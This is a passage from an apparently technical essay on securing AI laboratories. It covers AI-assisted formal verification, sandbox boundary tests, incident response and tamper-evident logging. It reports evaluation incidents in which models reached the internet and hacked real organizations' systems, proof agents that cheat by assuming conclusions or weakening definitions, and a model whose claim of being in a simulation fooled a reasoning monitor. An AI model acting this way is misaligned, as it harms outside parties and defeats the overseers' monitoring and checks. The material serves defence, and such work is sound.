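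Proofs also need maintenance. Changing a line of code can invalidate theorems far from it, and at seL4's average ratio, 100 new lines of code would require roughly 2,300 lines of proof. An update to the prover can also break a proof of unchanged code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The newest version of the prover searched differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, who works for AdaCore, a seller of such tools, expected the repair to take several days and put it off for years.

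Waiting for an updated proof is dangerous when a laboratory needs an urgent security fix. It can run the fixed version without a proof for a while, or keep the proven version with its known problem. Installing the fix is usually better, but the laboratory should then stop claiming that it runs verified software until the proof covers the new version.

### The defenders' reply

People who build verified systems accept most of these limits. The seL4 project argues that its assumptions are not defects, because reviewers can use a complete list of them to decide where to look. In the kernel's own code, reviewers can concentrate their careful manual checks on roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code instead of the whole kernel. An unverified kernel depends on the same processor, devices and configuration, and also on all of its own code being correct.

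Proofs also rule out whole classes of error. In seL4 and the verified parts of the Nitro engine, these include buffer overflows and invalid pointers, which attackers have used against kernels for decades. A proof of integrity would expose a mistake like Dirty Pipe, the Linux flaw that let a program write to read-only memory. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. Amazon has an interest in the method, but Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in systems they had not built.

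The reply is convincing about software flaws but weaker against a state agency that can choose its route, because it will probably avoid the verified code and look for a weakness in the GPU, the firmware or the staff. A verified hypervisor makes the most sense for a laboratory whose other boundaries are already good, or one that must run hostile code beside other customers' work.

### What AI has changed

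Until recently, most software was not worth verifying if a formal proof took 20 person-years of work. AI has very quickly reduced the effort needed to write proofs, though the published results measure different things.

*Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a newsletter, reports modest results from 2025 tests in which models received a specification and had to write both a program and its proof. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 82% in Dafny, a language with more automation. Real systems were harder, and an earlier tool succeeded on fewer than 20% of proofs from system projects, according to *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025).

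In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that a model small enough for a laboratory to run on its own machines had proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result, with GPT-4, was 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems. The small model had also trained on other seL4 proofs, and people had already stated every theorem and supplied the relevant definitions. *KVerus* (2026) came closer to new work by verifying 23 previously unverified functions in the memory manager of a Rust operating system.

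By the autumn, small teams were verifying whole programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V processors. Two people gave AI agents 6,058 prompts, and the agents worked for 2,153 hours. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and machine rental was extra. The subscriptions were flat-rate, so the same work might cost much more at metered prices. The $3,000 figure also leaves out the time of two experts, who chose the abstractions and rejected some that the agents proposed.

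*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that a proof costs a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and AI models. At $5 a line, a proof for a program as long as seL4 would cost about $44,000. The original seL4 proof took twenty person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 each. The comparison favors AI, because cryptographic functions have unusually clear specifications and a kernel has to handle interrupts and shared memory. Even if the AI proof cost ten times the estimate, it would cost about a ninth as much as the original.

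Other reports describe similar time savings. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes a proof about a programming language's safety rules that took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports moving a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks with parallel agents, although translating an existing proof is easier than inventing one.

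The largest result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind verified the core cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the proof reaches down to machine instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

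The proof is too long for anyone to read more than a little of it. Kohli and Chaudhuri put it at over three million lines. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million about the binary, so the two sources must be counting differently.

Nobody has to read the proof itself, because a small program checks it, whoever wrote it. AI can therefore be trusted more to write proofs than to review code, where a mistake or a hidden behaviour can go unnoticed. People do have to read what the proof assumes. Libnanews' *Signal* puts this at about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, three times the length of seL4's C code. The part that describes the processor can be reused in other projects. The proof also assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic functions behave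 as described.

An AI agent that can't prove a theorem may add the conclusion as an assumption, or quietly weaken the definition of isolation until the proof works. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software* found that current models still try to cheat. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a successful check doesn't show that the agent kept the intended statement. Its remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, list every assumption the proof depends on, and for some tasks have an independent program compare the result with the original statement. This applies separation of duties to proofs, and the agent should also have no write access to the specification.

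*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person's account of verifying a system from software to chip design in five weeks, concludes that AI has made proofs easier to produce but not, by itself, easier to trust. That seems right. The shortage is now of people who can read a specification and notice what it omits, and laboratories already have too few reviewers for the code that AI writes. DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri, quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, says there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software.

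AI may help most with maintaining proofs, since the specification usually stays the same and the proof checker can confirm each repair. Ochem eventually gave his broken proof to an AI agent. If repairs take hours instead of days, a company that changes its software every week could keep its proofs up to date.

For an ML laboratory, the lower price makes it reasonable to verify small programs that guard valuable things, such as the deployment check, the credential broker or the software behind an egress limit. The specification for an egress limit fits on one line. For a permitted rate r and a small allowed burst b, every period of length T must satisfy:

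data sent during the period ≤ r × T + b

A reviewer can understand the rule in a minute, and an agent can probably prove that a few hundred lines of code obey it. The laboratory still has to make sure that all outgoing traffic passes through that code, because the proof doesn't cover traffic that leaves another way, such as through a second network cable.

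## Testing the boundaries and acting when one fails

A boundary test checks what the running system currently does, while proofs, firewall rules and the privilege map describe how it ought to behave. The tester starts on the side with fewer privileges, attempts something the boundary should prevent, and confirms that the attempt fails. For example, an engineer can test whether traffic can leave through a second cable by trying to send some.

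### Writing and running the tests

For each boundary on the map, the assessor writes down at least one action that must fail, such as a program in the evaluation sandbox connecting to the model registry. This example describes a single attempt, and two people watching it will agree on the result. A statement like "The evaluation sandbox is isolated" is too vague for that.

These attempts look like attacks, so the assessor first gets written permission that names the systems, the hours and someone to call if anything goes wrong. A test should also do no harm if the boundary is missing. For example, the assessor can try to read a dummy checkpoint full of random numbers, and try to contact an outside machine that belongs to the laboratory.

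A boundary test has to run from where the workload runs and under the identity it uses, because an administrator's laptop takes a different route through the network and has different permissions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies sandbox isolation along three axes: the tools a model can use, its ability to break into the host machine, and its access to other systems over the network. An assessor should test these separately, because a model with no tool for making web requests can't reach the internet even when the network allows it, and nobody will notice the opening until someone adds such a tool.

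Settings can also change between runs, so a test of one run is weak evidence about a later one. *Isolation Levels*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes evaluation software in which every sandbox starts without internet access. But under the "standard" setting, which applies unless the operator chooses the strict one, each task sets its own network access.

An attempt can also fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary. If the registry is down, a connection from the sandbox will fail whatever the firewall does. The tester should repeat the request from a machine that is allowed to make it, and check that the firewall logged its refusal of the sandbox's attempt. If the permitted request fails too, the test is inconclusive.

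The laboratory should repeat the relevant tests after every change, which its deployment pipeline can do automatically. Some changes, such as a supplier's update, bypass the pipeline, so the tests also need to run on a schedule. On average, a fault stays open for half the interval between scheduled tests, or about 12 hours with daily tests and 15 days with monthly ones.

### A test table for the example laboratory

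| Action that must fail | Expected result | Evidence kept | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the evaluation sandbox, contact the laboratory's own machine on the public internet | Nothing arrives | Firewall refusals, the outside machine's log | Before every evaluation |
| From the evaluation sandbox, connect to the model registry | Firewall blocks the connection | Refusal, plus a successful connection from a permitted machine | Daily and after each network change |
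| With a training run's token, approve a registry entry or read another run's dummy checkpoint | Registry and weight store refuse | Both refusals, the entry before and after | Daily and after each permission change |
| On a serving machine, start an unsigned program, then a signed one that nobody approved | Deployment check blocks both | Hashes of the programs, both refusals | Weekly and after each change to the check |
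| Exceed the 1 Mbit/s egress cap by sending random data through every exit at once for ten minutes | At most 75 MB arrives, plus the permitted burst | Byte count at the receiving machine | Monthly and after each network change |
| Use a decoy key found on a training machine | No access, and the engineer on duty responds within five minutes | Times of use, alarm and response | Monthly, unannounced |
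| Keep reading a dummy file after a one-hour access grant expires | Transfer stops and a new request fails | Expiry time, time of the last byte | Weekly |
| As the administrator, delete a log entry | Log store refuses | Refusal, the surviving entry | Monthly |

The egress test has to use all the exits at the same time. If two exits each enforce their own 1 Mbit/s cap, each lets out 75 MB in ten minutes and passes when tested alone, but together they let out 150 MB. The test also has to run long enough that a permitted burst doesn't distort the average rate. With a permitted burst of 10 MB, a ten-second test would measure 9 Mbit/s through a correctly working 1 Mbit/s limiter.

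A decoy credential looks like a real key but gives no access. No legitimate program uses it, so any use is a reason for alarm. The laboratory can leave decoys where an intruder would search, such as start-up files, notebooks and scratch directories. In 2025, Anthropic listed honeypots, which are decoys of this general kind, among its monitoring measures. The test in the table checks the staff as well as the software, because an alarm sent to a mailbox nobody reads would fail it.

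### Evaluation environments that were still online

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that evaluation environments they had believed to be closed had an open route to the internet. All of the cases involved Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which builds and runs cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a failure. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access. In fact there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company, and neither knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in July. Some runs had reached the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic at first managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of runs that the first review had missed.

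Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and learned of it only when Irregular told the company. They also report that OpenAI disclosed a case that came from the same evaluation as Anthropic's. (It is separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.)

Google's case dates from May and affected three companies, but it became public only in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July. Google said it had not needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked.

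At least one of Anthropic's test containers had direct internet access, and an ordinary web request from inside it would probably have revealed the fault within seconds. This check is the first row of the table. A thorough version also tries a name lookup, a connection to a numerical address, and a request through every shared service the sandbox can use. Reading the test's instructions would not have helped, since they were wrong. Anthropic concluded that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

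The runs in Anthropic's four cases each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A one-minute check before each run would have added less than 0.2% to its length. Both companies should see the result, because each may otherwise assume that the other has checked.

A second easy check is whether a test's invented names belong to real websites. In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target shared a name with a real website, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the same coincidence in one of Google's. Test designers can look up every invented name, or use addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can use them.

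Anthropic has published the most detailed changes. It said it had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to start with no internet access, allow a connection only to the model's interface, and keep the interface's keys outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation, and should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, since an agent whose target is offline tends to look elsewhere. Internally, Anthropic moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that acts in real time.

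Google and Meta have given less detail. Google informed the three organizations and worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, but it didn't describe the changes. Meta promised a full retrospective, which it doesn't seem to have published yet. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned the company's containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorizing tests with reduced safeguards. In any such process, the person who approves turning off a safeguard should first have to see that day's result for the first row of the table.

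### When an alarm goes off

The engineer on duty should be able to stop any run without asking its owner or a manager. In the OpenAI incident, on-call staff looked into an early alert and advised that stopping was unnecessary. Stopping a run by mistake usually loses little work. The example laboratory saves a checkpoint every hour, so stopping a training run loses 30 minutes of work on average.

Software can act before the engineer does. When Anthropic's new monitor detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The engineer then has to contain whatever has already happened:

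1. Cut off the segment. The gateway loads rules that the laboratory wrote in advance, which close every route except the outward link for logs. The rules must also drop connections that are already open, because many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections and would let a transfer finish.
2. Revoke the credentials. The token issuer stops renewing the compromised identity, and every service that accepts its tokens adds it to a list of refused identities. Waiting for a one-hour token to expire could give a thief enough time to copy the weights over a fast link.
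3. Replace every long-lived secret that the compromised program could have read. The reach calculation supplies the list.
4. Pause the machine and save its memory and disk for investigators. The saved copy may contain weights, so it needs the same protection as a checkpoint.
5. Tell anyone outside who may be affected. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the three organizations on 27 July.

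How much work is disrupted by cutting off access depends on how the laboratory has divided its systems. If 40 training runs share a credential, revoking it stops all of them, whereas separate identities let the engineer stop only one. Cutting off the whole training cluster closes three of the laboratory's eight routes without a noticeable effect on customers. Cutting off the weight store prevents training jobs from saving checkpoints, but serving machines that have already loaded the weights keep answering requests.

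An unannounced rehearsal will show how long the response takes. The maximum loss is the permitted transfer rate multiplied by that time. If the engineer needs two hours to cut off the segment, a thief limited to 1 Mbit/s can take 900 MB, or 0.045% of the weights. At 1 Gbit/s, the thief can take 45% in the same two hours. A laboratory that can't respond quickly at night therefore needs a lower rate limit.

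Restarting a run should require more people than stopping it. Someone other than the run's owner should confirm that the failed test now passes, and the laboratory should add that test to its table permanently. OpenAI has set a stricter condition for its most sensitive work, keeping a significant number of workloads paused until it has fully moved them to environments that meet a new security standard.

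### Keeping logs out of reach

If an intruder can edit the log, the theft may leave no trace. The example laboratory's administrator can reach all six assets, so a log store under the same identity system would let anyone with that account remove the evidence. The log store needs its own administrators and logins. Other programs should be able to add entries to it but not change or delete them.

Hashes can make later changes visible. The store computes a running value for each new entry:

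hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Measured boot uses this calculation. Changing an old entry changes every value after it. If the store sends the latest value to a separate machine once an hour, even the store's administrators can't rewrite entries older than an hour without creating a mismatch.

The hashes don't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. A compromised training job can fail to report that it read a file, so the weight store should record the read and the firewall should record the connection. Numbering the entries from each source also helps, because a gap or a sudden silence can then raise an alarm.

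Monitors have the same weakness if they depend on what the monitored program reports. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It would have missed one of the three incidents the company first disclosed, because the model wrote that the environment was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A firewall record of a connection to a public address would not have depended on the model's description.

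Laboratories also need to keep logs long enough to investigate failures they discover months later. Anthropic found the January case in August, so a laboratory that deleted its records after 90 days would no longer have had the relevant logs. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. The review found no further cases of similar severity. NIST considers automated transcript review a new technique and expects evaluators to keep combining it with manual inspection.

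### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds a hole proves there is one. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how likely the testers were to find a hole if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an exploitable hole exists, and let d be the chance that the testers would find it. After a clean result:

P(hole remains) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

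Suppose p is 50%. If the hole is of a kind that criminals would use, and the testers have a 60% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the probability to 29%. If only a leading state agency would find such a hole, the testers' chance might be 5%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 49%. (The figures are illustrative.)

Five outside testers working for four weeks put in about 0.4 person-years of work. The SL5 adversary that Thiergart and colleagues describe has about 1,000 people working for years. Over two years, that adversary would put in roughly 5,000 times as much work as the testers, with expertise that they don't have.

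Internal tests, outside red teams and audits miss different things. Internal tests are easy to run every day, and they are the best way to notice that a boundary has recently stopped working. But they cover only the boundaries that someone thought to list, and the people who write them often share the builders' assumptions.

A red team attacks the system as an intruder would and can find paths that nobody listed. Its findings cover only the weeks of testing and the systems it had permission to attack. An outside supplier's systems are often excluded because the laboratory can't give permission on the supplier's behalf.

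Auditors check whether controls exist, who is responsible for them and whether people follow them. They can discover that staff bypass a control every week, which a network probe can't detect. But they mostly work from samples and documents, within a scope they agree on with the company, and they rarely try to break in.

By May 2025, Anthropic had security certifications that required audits, had made important improvements after outside audits of its early ASL-3 design, and ran red-team exercises and penetration tests. None of this revealed the open route in the evaluation environment. The work concentrated on protecting the weights, and the faulty environment belonged to a supplier and had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Anthropic later wrote that its security effort in 2026 had also overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An assessor should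 therefore ask what was out of scope before reading any findings. METR's investigation of the four incidents has an unusually wide scope. It will initially last eight weeks, and METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

A test that finds no flaws is stronger evidence of security when the tester resembles the adversary. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for flaws in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is much better evidence that the sandbox can contain that model than a human team's report, but it still takes many attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest escape rate p consistent with the result at 95% confidence comes from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failed attempts,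 the true rate could still be 1%, or about 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

The laboratory can't hire testers as capable as a state agency, but it can give its testers a head start. Five people probably won't find an unknown kernel flaw within a month, so the laboratory can give them full control of one training machine, as if they had found one, and ask them to reach the weights of another run. Provos and colleagues likewise assumed a successful compromise when they designed OpenSSH's monitor. The exercise doesn't measure how hard the first machine is to take over, but it tests whether the remaining boundaries hold afterwards. The laboratory can repeat it with a stolen administrator account, a malicious supplier update or a dishonest approver.
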